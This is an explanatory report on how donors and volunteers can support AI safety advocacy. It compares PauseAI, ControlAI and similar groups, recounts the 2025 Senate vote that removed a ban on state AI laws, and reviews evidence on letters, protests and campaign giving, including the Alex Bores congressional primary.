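- **European Parliament:** Eight members attended a conference. One of them, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, suggested restricting AI development beyond certain levels of capability.

The British letter has the clearest link to a company's actions. Google DeepMind had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute pre-release access to Gemini 3 Pro. The company may have planned this anyway, but few protest groups have even this much evidence of influence.

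PauseAI spent less than $600,000 on all its work from 2023 to mid-2026, or roughly $13,000 per country per year. In mid-2026 it said that $300,000 a year would keep it running. At that budget, $1,000 funds a little over a day of its work. With $1 million it could hire regional organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser, and with $3.5 million it could also run paid campaigns and give national groups about ten times as much money. PauseAI says donations pay for things like volunteer stipends, events, software and support for national groups.

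The group expected to run out of money in October 2026. Anyone thinking of giving now may want to ask whether it has raised the money it needed, how long any new funds will last, and which staff it has kept.

### When a movement becomes a constituency

PauseAI's plan depends on politicians noticing its supporters, but it may have too few. ControlAI's mailing list is much larger, with 180,000 subscribers in spring 2026, about three-quarters of them American. About 2% of subscribers act when ControlAI asks them to contact a lawmaker, so one appeal produces about 2,700 messages from Americans. That is about six for each district in the House of Representatives, which a congressional office might overlook. ControlAI hopes to expand the list to 2 million with $50 million. If the same share responded, each district would get about 70 messages, which an office would probably notice.

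da Rui and Fournes reply that a local group can achieve more than a mailing list of the same size, because its members persuade people who know them. They cite research on Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went were distinguished mainly by their ties to other participants and their experience of organising. This is a good reason to recruit through friends, but it does not show that PauseAI can recruit enough of them.

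Governments sometimes act without any public pressure. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, cited the "Fable ban", a move by the US administration against an Anthropic model. Fournes conceded the point but argued that a president can drop such a policy as quickly as he adopted it. He thought only lasting public support would protect a pause from such a reversal.

Another commenter broadly agreed with PauseAI's strategy but had not donated because the group does not operate in the US or China, where companies build the most advanced AI. The commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers started it than if Australian ones did, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Volunteers from PauseAI Australia answered that a group of middle-sized countries could propose terms that neither superpower would see as surrender.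 They also pointed out that Australians cannot lobby Congress as constituents. That explains why they volunteer in Australia, but donors can fund work in either country. If the guess is right, a dollar spent in Australia has to buy three times as much political support as a dollar spent in the US to help a treaty equally, which it might, given how little PauseAI spends per country.

ControlAI has had the same argument. One commenter wanted at least 90% of its growth to be in the US, saying that Congress mostly derides even the EU's existing AI law. ControlAI replied that two or three determined middle powers could start negotiations and let the US take over later. It plans to spend 60% of its advertising budget in the US.

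### PauseAI US

Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare researcher, leads PauseAI US. In its appeal for donations, PauseAI US (2024), the group planned to spend $260,000 a year on salaries, about $24,000 on running costs and up to $15,000 on events. It was short of money because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it several advances but nothing in the main round. It needed $150,000 for the first half of 2025, and one reader gave $90,000.

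PauseAI US had about 30 local groups in spring 2026 and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year. In April it brought volunteers to Washington to learn lobbying and meet staff from their representatives' offices, as *PauseCon US* had advertised. Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, spoke to 16 congressional offices in his first few months in the city in 2024 and found that many had never heard anyone raise the loss of control over AI.

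PauseAI US expects to do most of its good without winning a pause. The group argues that when some people openly demand a pause, politicians who propose ordinary safety rules look moderate. It would consider strong regulation an improvement even if no pause follows. But it is hard to tell whether a bill passed because a protest outside an AI company made it look moderate, so donors can learn little from the protests about how well this strategy works.

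In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about AI safety giving, planned to give the group $40,000, enough to cover about seven weeks of its 2024 budget. Research on protests had made him more confident that peaceful ones help, although the best studies covered nationwide protests. He also valued the group's letter-writing campaigns, which he thought no other group was running. He expected most of the benefit to come from the small chance that the protests grow very large, perhaps after an accident. Large grantmakers did not support the group, so his gift was unlikely to displace theirs.

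The two PauseAI groups disagree with ControlAI about whom to recruit. PauseAI US welcomes artists worried about copyright, actors who want to protect their likenesses, and climate activists, because a pause would help with all their concerns. PauseAI has run a campaign that starts with jobs and moves on to extinction. ControlAI counts it as a failure when its staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons. It fears that a movement built on a vague dislike of AI will accept rules that leave superintelligence legal. A broad movement can grow faster, but its members may leave once they have won a smaller concession. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

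### Objections to campaigning for a pause

Many people think a pause is impossible. Dickens agrees that it will probably fail, but he donated anyway because he thinks every other plan is worse. PauseAI answers that believing a pause will fail helps make it fail, and that voters who care about catastrophic risk would strengthen any serious safety law. The second argument is stronger, but it fits PauseAI better than ControlAI. PauseAI says it would support another policy if a better one came along, while ControlAI regards half-measures as inadequate.

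Campaigners could also make things worse. One critic of ControlAI's plan pointed out that early warnings about AI had inspired Elon Musk and others to found OpenAI, and predicted that frightened governments would race to build superintelligence as a weapon. ControlAI replied that entrepreneurs and AI researchers had acted as people in those roles do, whereas democratic governments should be more cautious because they spread decisions among many people. A supporter added that politics had been reasonably effective at limiting atomic weapons, but another commenter objected that political decisions had also led very effectively to their creation.

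History supports the critic, but by late 2026 governments already know that AI matters for military power. They are unlikely to learn that from another briefing, but they may learn that the winner of the race could lose control of AI too. The risk of backfiring was therefore probably greater ten years ago than it is now, though it is still a reason to prefer campaigners who talk about loss of control over those who warn that China might win.

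A reader of the 2024 appeal worried that public campaigns would make AI safety a partisan issue. PauseAI US described itself as bipartisan and said it would keep the same message whichever party held office. ControlAI also says it is strictly non-partisan, and its British amendment had Labour and Conservative sponsors. But a group can't control who takes up its message, and if one party adopted the demand for a pause, the other might reject it for that reason alone.

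Some also fear that companies will take over the movement, for example by helping to write weak rules that protect them from competitors. A PauseAI organiser said that the danger is real and that a single clear demand makes a takeover easier to spot. At a meeting of national groups, a volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI. Within minutes, a colleague with experience of climate campaigns warned that companies had used similar schemes for greenwashing.

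Some of PauseAI's claims have also drawn complaints. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who joined the London march over present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards. Someone who attended said this did not happen. By their account, each table listed its worries, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The attendee also said that PauseAI's speaker on the march never mentioned extinction. These are small matters compared with the size of the march, but donors who cannot attend have to rely on PauseAI's own reports.

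### Whether gifts to PauseAI US do net harm

The harshest criticism of PauseAI US concerns how Elmore treats other people who work on AI safety. The commenter davekasten, replying to da Rui and Fournes, accused her of repeated personal attacks on him, on the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and on Amanda Askell of Anthropic. He said she had compared him to a supporter of slavery after he went to a conference that Anthropic staff also attended, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky had publicly objected to her attacks on Askell. He thinks this behavior makes it hard for other groups to work with PauseAI US. He said he would not donate to it while she was there, or to PauseAI while that group kept the same name and, in his view, played down how closely the two were once linked.

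Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, replied that Elmore confronts people who join AI companies by telling them she believes their work is morally wrong, a belief he shares. He said the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices. Another commenter called his reply about Elmore evasive because the complaint was about personal attacks, not that belief. A third read Elmore's posts, liked many of them and thought she probably did more good than harm. PauseAI said Fournes would answer the point about the groups' shared history when he returned from leave.

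Davekasten had recently told some people that giving to PauseAI US made sense for them, given their values. But his complaint suggests that a gift could do harm if the quarrels make other groups less effective. If other US groups spent $30 million a year on AI policy and the quarrels made their work 1% less effective, that would waste $300,000 a year, about as much as PauseAI US planned to spend in total. Nobody has measured the loss, and it could be much smaller or larger.

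A small gift probably adds less to any harm from Elmore's posts than the calculation implies. She can post for free, so an extra $1,000 is more likely to pay for training volunteers than for more arguments. Money that keeps the whole organisation open also supports her public role, so the charge of net harm is a serious concern for someone giving $90,000 but less so for someone giving $100. Either donor can read her posts before deciding, since she has said they represent the view PauseAI US wants to put across.

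### Groups that want narrower rules

Donors who oppose a pause, or doubt that anyone will achieve one, can support groups that want AI companies to meet specific rules. Encode co-sponsored two California bills. The governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. The second, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode also filed in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Dickens considers Encode fairly open about its work and fairly focused on the largest risks, though less so than ControlAI.

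Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies in Washington and looks well funded. Someone there told Dickens that its political action committee still depends on small donors, because the law caps each person's contribution. The committee is therefore one of the few places where $1,000 might matter to a group with rich backers. Dickens found ARI "pretty opaque" and had not decided how much to trust it. A donor could ask which candidates the committee supported in 2026 and which bills ARI helped to change.

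Dickens judges these groups partly by whether they would help bring about a global ban, so a donor who opposes a ban has reason to rank them differently. For that donor, ControlAI's single-mindedness is a drawback, and Encode's part in passing SB 53 counts for more than ControlAI's 125 signatures. Dickens also supports some narrower measures, including protecting whistleblowers and monitoring the computing power used for AI. He thinks these would help even if they weren't enough to prevent extinction.

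Groups with moderate demands can also fail for lack of money. By June 2025, the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for federal safety rules, had run out of money, laid off most of its staff and stopped most of its work. It said that to restart it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or at least $900,000 in all. A $1,000 gift could not have reopened it, but regular gifts from several hundred people while it was still running might have paid for some of its staff.

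## Letters, calls and protests: the 2025 fight over state AI laws

People without money to give can write to a lawmaker, call the lawmaker's office or join a march. ControlAI and PauseAI organise all of these, but the best-known success came from a much wider group. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and thousands of Americans told their senators to oppose it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban.

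### How the ban failed

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed a ban on state AI laws in 2024. In May 2025 House Republicans added it to President Trump's "big, beautiful" tax bill, as Fortune (2025) reported. Supporters wanted one set of national rules instead of fifty and feared that state laws would help China catch up. Opposition grew mostly after the House had passed the bill, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, admitted in June that she hadn't known the 940-page bill contained the ban.

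The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule keeps out measures that have little to do with the budget. To get around this rule, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the ban in the Senate, tied the ban to federal grants, so that states that regulated AI would lose money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how this backfired when campaigners warned that states could lose their share of $42 billion for broadband, not just of the $500 million meant for AI.

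The ban still looked likely to pass until the day before the vote. The times below come mostly from Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, and the part about LawAI, a legal research group, from Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday 29 June 2025 | Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the ban, agrees with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on copying artists' likenesses |
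| Sunday night | LawAI produces an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work |
| Monday, 8 a.m. | Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, asks the podcaster Steve Bannon for airtime, and they spend hours urging listeners to contact their senators |
| Monday, 8 p.m. | Blackburn abandons the deal |
| Monday, 9 p.m. | She files an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the ban |
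| Tuesday, after 4 a.m. | The Senate passes the amendment, 99–1 |

The fight was closer than the final count suggests. Blackburn and two other Republican opponents, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, brought the Democrats to 50 votes, one short of a majority. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, supplied the 51st. Once the ban was going to lose, the other Republicans had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted against removing it, was opposing every amendment on principle, according to Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*.

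### What the messages contributed

Davis told Nguyen that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts" with their senators that day. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped gather over 25,000 petitions from voters during the campaign. Both counts come from campaigners and may include some of the same people. PauseAI US had run a letter-writing campaign in May.

Spread evenly over the 53 Republican senators, 9,000 contacts would come to about 170 each, less than a typical member of Congress receives on an ordinary day. *Writing Your Representatives* (Dickens, 2025) cites figures of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a typical member in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 a week more recently. But a wavering senator's office would have noticed if most of the calls had gone there.

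Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis had changed the outcome of the vote. A lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, which was on the winning side, agreed, but Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Both men also had access that ordinary callers don't. Bannon spoke to Blackburn himself, and Davis pressed Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. Trump never made the public statement that might have held Republicans together.

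Other influential people had been pressing senators for weeks. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). A Republican and a Democrat led a letter from 260 state lawmakers, at least one from every state, according to Encode. These officials had their own laws to protect. Parents whose children had died after online harm also appealed to senators (WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*). Thierer told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans made the difference (AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*).

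Fear of losing control over AI seems to have mattered little. Blackburn accepted the ban while she believed it would spare laws protecting children and artists, and changed her mind when that became doubtful. Transformer credits AI safety groups with building much of the coalition but thinks a ban limited to laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about those risks, also thinks they had essentially nothing to do with the result. Blackburn's deal is good evidence for this view, because she was ready to vote for it even though it would have stopped states from regulating the most dangerous AI for five years.

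The calls probably helped, because they came on the day when one senator's decision mattered most. The callers also had the support of governors, children's charities and a famous podcaster. People who write to Congress about extinction can't count on having such allies.

### Federal pre-emption since the vote

Supporters of pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, soon tried again. In November 2025 the Trump administration and technology lobbyists were trying to put a ban on state AI laws into a defence bill, according to an opinion article in UnHerd (2025). The next month Trump signed an executive order telling officials to list state AI laws for the Attorney General to challenge, and threatening those states' broadband money. Such an order can put pressure on states, but it can't repeal their laws.

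Congress then turned to proposals that offered something in return for freezing state AI laws. After the 2025 vote, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that "freezing state AI laws without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter". In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected, some within hours. An AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

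By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). Democrats then won both houses. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party should act before the 2028 presidential election. Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the president, who wants light regulation, could veto any bill. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

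State laws have therefore survived so far, but the next fight will be harder to explain to people who might call Congress. In 2025 callers only had to ask for the ban to be removed. A voter who calls about a bill like Obernolte and Trahan's has to decide whether its federal rules are worth three years without new state rules.

### Experiments with emails and phone calls

A single campaign can't show how much messages matter, because nobody knows how senators would have voted without them. Two studies, both summarised by Dickens, avoided this problem by randomising which state legislators would hear from constituents about an upcoming bill.

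| | Bergan (2009) | Bergan and Cole |
|---|---|---|
| State | New Hampshire | Michigan |
| Contact | Emails | Phone calls |
| Messages per legislator | About 3 | 22, 33 or 65 |
| Rise in votes for the bill | 20 percentage points | 12 percentage points |

These are very large effects for so little effort. In Michigan, the legislators who got 65 calls moved slightly less than those who got fewer. The difference could be chance, but it may mean that extra calls stop helping at some point.

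The results may not carry over to Congress. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails is one per 1,000 constituents. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people and would have to receive about 760 emails to match that rate. One appeal from ControlAI to its mailing list produces about six messages per district. Members of Congress also face more pressure from their parties and lobbyists, and staff sort the messages before the members see any.

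Each experiment also covered only one bill, and neither bill was about AI. AI companies can spend heavily against a law they dislike, which should make votes harder to change. But many lawmakers have no settled view on AI, which should make them easier to persuade. No experiment shows which effect is larger.

Congressional staff say that contact from voters matters. In a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, senior staff ranked visits from constituents above personal messages, personal messages above lobbyists, and lobbyists above form letters. Dickens doubts the ranking because politicians' staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to voters. Lobbyists have told him the opposite, but they also have an obvious reason to say so.

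Experiments on lobbying are inconclusive. Camp and colleagues (2024) ran four in two state legislatures and found no significant effect on lawmakers' positions. But they worked with only three lobbyists, who met each lawmaker once or twice, while experienced lobbyists say their influence comes from relationships built over years.

### What it costs to change a vote

Dickens used the two experiments to estimate how many messages it would take to change the outcome of one vote. He calculated how much a message raises support for a bill among legislators, then multiplied that by the chance that a small rise in support changes the result.

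A simplified version for Michigan shows how this works. The state has 148 legislators, so 22 calls to each would take 3,256 calls. If those calls raised support by 12 points, each point took about 271 calls. Suppose each extra point has a 2% chance of changing the result. Changing one result then takes, on average:

271 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 13,600 calls

Dickens assumed smaller effects than the experiments found, to be cautious, and his median for Michigan is 17,000 messages.

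| | Messages (median) | Cost (median) | 90% range for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 | $440,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
| California | Not given | $3.1 million | $220,000 to $27 million |
| US Congress | 2.2 million | $58 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The ranges are wide because many of the inputs are guesses:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Effect of a message on a state legislator | Two experiments, reduced by judgement |
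| Chance that a small shift changes a result | Records of votes in Congress, which Dickens also applies to states |
| Messages needed in a larger place | Assumed to grow in line with population |
| Extra difficulty of moving Congress | A guess that doubles the number |
| Value of volunteers' time | A guess that works out at about $26 a message |

Going from Michigan to Congress multiplies the number of messages by about 130. Doubling for difficulty explains part of this, but the remaining factor of 65 is still high, since the US has only about 34 times as many people as Michigan. The results for Congress and California would both fit a starting population of five to six million, roughly the average of Michigan and New Hampshire. Using Michigan's own population instead would nearly halve the estimate for Congress, from 2.2 million messages to about 1.2 million, which is still well within Dickens's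 range.

The value placed on the writer's time matters even more. Dickens had in mind well-paid readers who write each letter themselves. At $20 an hour, a letter that takes 15 minutes costs $5 instead of $26, which cuts the cost for Congress to $11 million. A form letter takes about a tenth of the time but probably persuades less.

The mean can also mislead, so the median seems the safer guide here. Dickens's mean cost for Congress is $17 million, less than a third of the median, because the small chance that messages work extremely well has a large effect on the mean. He accepts that the mean is the right number in theory, but dislikes that it makes a campaign look better the less anyone knows about it.

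Dickens estimates that 19,000 messages have about a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress. The estimate applies only to campaigns of ordinary size, so it doesn't imply that sending two million letters at once would guarantee a law. By the same arithmetic, the 9,000 contacts Davis counted had about a 0.5% chance. If those contacts did change the result in 2025, the estimate is far too low for a close vote with one or two undecided senators. If the estimate is about right, other pressures probably decided the vote. Both explanations could be partly true, because the estimate averages over many votes, most of which were never close.

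It also covers only bills that come to a vote, which most never do, and it doesn't measure whether a bill would make AI safer. Dickens thinks he would pay $58 million for a national version of California's SB 53, the safety law that Encode co-sponsored, and would rather spend the money on that than on more alignment research, though he says this is "not an obvious call".

The comparison between places is more reliable than any single figure, because the same guesses affect every figure. Changing a vote costs about a nineteenth as much in California as in Congress. Dickens thinks California's rules matter less than national ones, but not ten times less. If so, a Californian with time for only one letter would usually do more good by writing about a state bill. A ban on state AI laws would have blocked legislation in the places where a letter probably does the most good.

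### What protests achieve

It is hard to tell whether a protest changed people's minds or happened because they were already changing. Some researchers separate the two using rain, which keeps people at home and falls on a county regardless of its politics. If places that were unexpectedly dry on the day of a protest later vote differently from unexpectedly wet ones, the protest is the likely cause.

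Madestam and colleagues (2013) applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the US on 15 April 2009. In counties where it rained that day, Republicans won fewer votes in a later election, a difference equal to about 1% of the county's population. Rain on that day did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, and rain on nearly all of 627 other dates predicted the later result less well. Democrats did not gain votes where it rained, so the rallies seem to have brought more Republicans out to vote without converting many opponents.

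Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed this study and four others that used the weather.

| Protest | Estimated effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.6 points | Neighbouring counties share weather, so the result may look more certain than it is |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental goals up 0.9 points; fewer birth defects ten years later | The change in attitudes is clear only among people under 20 at the time |
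| Women's March, 2017 | Women candidates' vote share up 2.5 points | Rain did not predict turnout, so the researchers combined several weather measures |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Weather before the protests predicted votes too |
| Violent civil rights-era protests, 1960s | Democratic share of the white vote down 5.6 points | Covers violent protest only |

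Dickens left the Black Lives Matter study out of his combined estimate because rain in late April, a month before the protests, had nearly the same apparent effect. For the three remaining peaceful protests, he found an average gain of 1.6 points. For Earth Day, he used the effect on attitudes in place of the effect on votes. To account for possible unpublished studies that found no effect, he added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. This lowered the average to 0.8 points, which was barely statistically significant.

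He is 90% confident that protests work in some settings. He had given money to PauseAI US and admits he would prefer protests to work, but he shows his calculations and made an extra effort to test them. His conclusion seems reasonable for the kind of protest he studied.

Protests of that kind are very different from an AI safety march. The peaceful protests were all nationwide, and their demands already had wide support. The London march in February 2026 drew only about 300 people. Dickens found no good evidence on small protests, although he suspects that they help. An unpopular or unfamiliar demand may also be more likely to backfire, and many voters have never heard anyone call for a pause. Small marches can still give volunteers practice and keep them involved, as PauseAI hopes, but the weather studies didn't measure those effects.

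The evidence against violence is stronger. Wasow (2020), who studied the 1960s protests, also found that peaceful ones helped the Democrats, but he reached that result by comparing similar counties, so peaceful protests may have been more common where opinion was already moving. His finding on violent protests relied on variation in rainfall, which makes it harder to explain that way.

Disruptive protest that harms nobody, such as blocking a road, is harder to judge. Its defenders argue that a radical group makes moderate ones look more reasonable, much as PauseAI US hopes to do for ordinary safety rules. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polls by Ostarek and colleagues (2024) in which support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7% after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in Britain in 2022. Other news could have caused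 a rise that small, and greater public support for a charity does not necessarily lead to new laws. The Climate Emergency Fund also pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in showing that they work. After reading more widely, Dickens calls the evidence on disruption mixed and remains sceptical of Stop AI, a group that uses such tactics.

Counting favourable studies won't resolve this. As a commenter on *Protest movements*, a summary of research by the Social Change Lab, pointed out, 1,000 studies of something useless would still produce about 50 positive results by chance. Someone choosing between two AI protests has better reason to join the peaceful one.

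### Writing a useful letter

Tests of different messages could show volunteers which arguments about AI persuade people. The AI Safety and Governance Fund has run some, and Dickens gave it $10,000 because he expected the tests to be cheap. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* includes no sample sizes or results from these tests, so letter-writers can't use it to choose an argument. The 2025 campaign suggests that child safety moves more senators than extinction does. But a lawmaker who hears only about children can satisfy the letter-writer with a law on chatbots for teenagers. People who worry most about losing control of AI should probably say so, and mention other harms only if they care about them too.

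*Talking to Congress*, from a project at the training programme AI Safety Camp, recommends making a specific request, giving a personal reason for it, and learning what the legislator already works on. A good letter might name a bill, ask for a yes or no vote, say that the writer lives in the district, and explain in a few sentences why the bill matters to them. Undecided lawmakers are the best to write to.

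Naming a bill matters because both experiments tested messages about an upcoming vote. When Dickens looked in 2025, the form letters from ControlAI and on the website for MIRI's book expressed general concern about AI instead. Such letters may make lawmakers more aware of the issue, but the experiments are not evidence that they would have the same effect on votes.

Dickens recommends that people write a personal letter if they have time and otherwise send a form letter, which takes about two minutes. Staff rank office visits highest, so visits are worth considering for people who can make them. They rated phone calls slightly below letters and emails, but a call makes more sense when the vote is only hours away, as it was on 30 June 2025.

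## Giving to a candidate: the Alex Bores campaign

Donors can help elect lawmakers who want to regulate AI, instead of trying to persuade those already in office. On 20 October 2025 Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, announced that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. The same day Eric Neyman, who had written about political giving for several years, published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. He called the campaign one of the best donation opportunities he had ever encountered and planned to give $7,000, the legal maximum. Bores lost the primary eight months later. Neyman had put numbers on his reasoning and updated them before the vote, so readers can compare his forecast with the result.

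Bores, a former software engineer, had made AI safety his first priority in the Assembly. The version of his RAISE Act that the legislature passed required developers of the most expensive AI models to follow a safety plan and report serious incidents. It also barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. The governor signed a weaker version in December 2025.

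### How many votes $3,500 buys

The district is safely Democratic, so the winner of the Democratic primary would almost certainly take the seat. Neyman worked out what it would cost to raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point:

1. In an ordinary primary, about $100 of extra advertising wins one vote. Neyman tripled this to $300 because Manhattan campaigns are well funded and advertising there is expensive.
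2. He saw a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. Spending $300,000 on 1,000 votes would therefore add 1.6 points to Bores's chance of winning, at about $190,000 a point.
3. Early money does more, because unions and politicians prefer to endorse someone who looks able to win. Neyman valued a dollar on launch day at 2.5 times a dollar in 2026, which cut the cost to $75,000 a point.
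4. A well-funded Bores might provoke his opponents into spending more. Neyman made gifts about 10% less effective to allow for this, which brought the cost to $85,000 a point.

At that price, $3,500 on launch day raised Bores's chance of winning by about 0.04 points, or one in 2,400.

A simple calculation shows roughly where the 1.6% comes from. Suppose the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from zero to 30 points, so it has a one in 30 chance of being under one point. With three serious candidates, Bores has a two in three chance of being in the top two, and then an even chance of being the one who loses:

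1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%

A more detailed model gave 1.45%. Neyman expected about 90,000 voters, so 1,000 votes would be slightly more than one percentage point. He therefore raised the estimate to 1.6%.

The weakest input is the cost of a vote, which Neyman put at $100 while admitting that he had no good source for it. Another donor rebuilt the model with ranges instead of single numbers and got a middle range of $36,000 to $380,000 a point. Neyman's was $40,000 to $170,000, and the cost of a vote accounts for most of the difference in width.

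Tom Smith, who volunteered for Bores, points to Iowa's 2026 Democratic Senate primary for comparison. Zach Wahls led the polls by about 15 points until a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting Josh Turek, who won by about 25. If the money caused the whole swing, it moved the margin by about 75,000 votes, at roughly $130 per vote. Smith guesses $200, to allow for other causes. Neyman's $100 therefore looks a little low but not absurd. However, people remember the races where money seemed to work, so one large swing is a poor guide to the average.

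### What the seat was worth

Neyman thought that wise decisions by the US government, compared with unwise ones, would lower existential risk by about 5 percentage points. He gave Congress 10% of the credit for those decisions and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubled the result, because Bores might do as much good in other ways, for example as a cabinet secretary:

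0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002

Electing Bores would therefore reduce existential risk by one in 5,000, and donating $3,500 on launch day would reduce it by about one in 12 million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the donation would save about 660 lives in expectation. A donor who accepts these inputs will find few better uses for the money. But the inputs are guesses about politics that nobody can test, and the estimate falls by a factor of ten if Bores would make Congress 0.2% better instead of 2%.

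Neyman also compared the seat with other uses of money. At $85,000 a point, a whole victory is worth $8.5 million, which he thought could start about ten people on careers in AI policy. He expected Bores to do substantially more good than those ten. (He wasn't claiming that $8.5 million would guarantee a win.)

The value of the seat also depends on what kind of regulation a donor wants. One reader noticed that Bores described safety as good for innovation and praised public funding for a new AI research centre in New York, and feared that he would resist a ban on advanced AI more firmly than the average Democrat. Donors to PauseAI might reasonably share that worry, but donors who want laws like the RAISE Act could ignore it.

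### The April update

Two months before the primary, Neyman published *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. He also thought a close result was about 1.5 times as likely as before, and this was the estimate that directly affected the value of a donation, because a donation matters only if the race is close. Outside groups had meanwhile bought so much advertising that each extra dollar won fewer votes.

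| | Launch day, October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that $3,500 of advertising wins | 12 | 5 |
| Chance that one more vote decides the race | 1 in 62,500 | About 1 in 42,000 |
| Bonus for early money | 2.5 times | None |
| Discount for provoking opponents | 10% | Not applied |
| Rise in the chance of winning | 0.04 points | 0.012 points |
| Cost of one point | $85,000 | About $290,000 |

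The April column applies Neyman's changes to his original model, and the result matches his own answer of "a little over 0.01%". Gifts had become about 3.4 times less effective. Neyman still considered them the best option for making AI go well, partly because he now thought the seat was worth more. Bores had become a national figure on AI, and other Democrats in Congress would probably look to him for advice.

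Volunteering had become relatively more attractive. If $700 of advertising wins a vote and a volunteer needs five to ten hours to win one, an hour of volunteering is worth $70 to $140. Smith estimated that a good canvasser on the streets of Manhattan won a third of a vote per hour and a weak one won a tenth. Neyman guessed that talking to friends in the district won about one vote per hour, but this was limited by how many friends the volunteer had there.

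### The money and the result

In November 2025 Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation of AI, named Bores as its first target. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Neyman thought its real aim was to make an example of an underdog, so that if Bores lost, the network could take the credit and frighten other politicians away from AI safety. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, had done this to the Senate candidate Katie Porter in 2024.

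A rival network, Public First, supported Bores. It includes the 501(c)(4) Public First Action and separate super PACs for candidates of each party. Staff at AI companies also gave to him directly.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| **For Bores** | |
| Anthropic employees, gifts to the campaign | $186,000 |
| 16 OpenAI employees, gifts to the campaign | $86,000 |
| Public First | About $15 million |
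| You Can Push Back, founded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen | Nearly $2 million |
| **Against Bores or for his rival Micah Lasher** | |
| Leading the Future | Over $8.1 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York | $10 million |

The Anthropic figure comes from Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* and covers gifts up to about the end of March. The OpenAI figure comes from *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local about how staff had backed the candidate their president wanted to defeat. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) gives the sums for the two networks. Larsen's sum is from Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and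 Bloomberg's is from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

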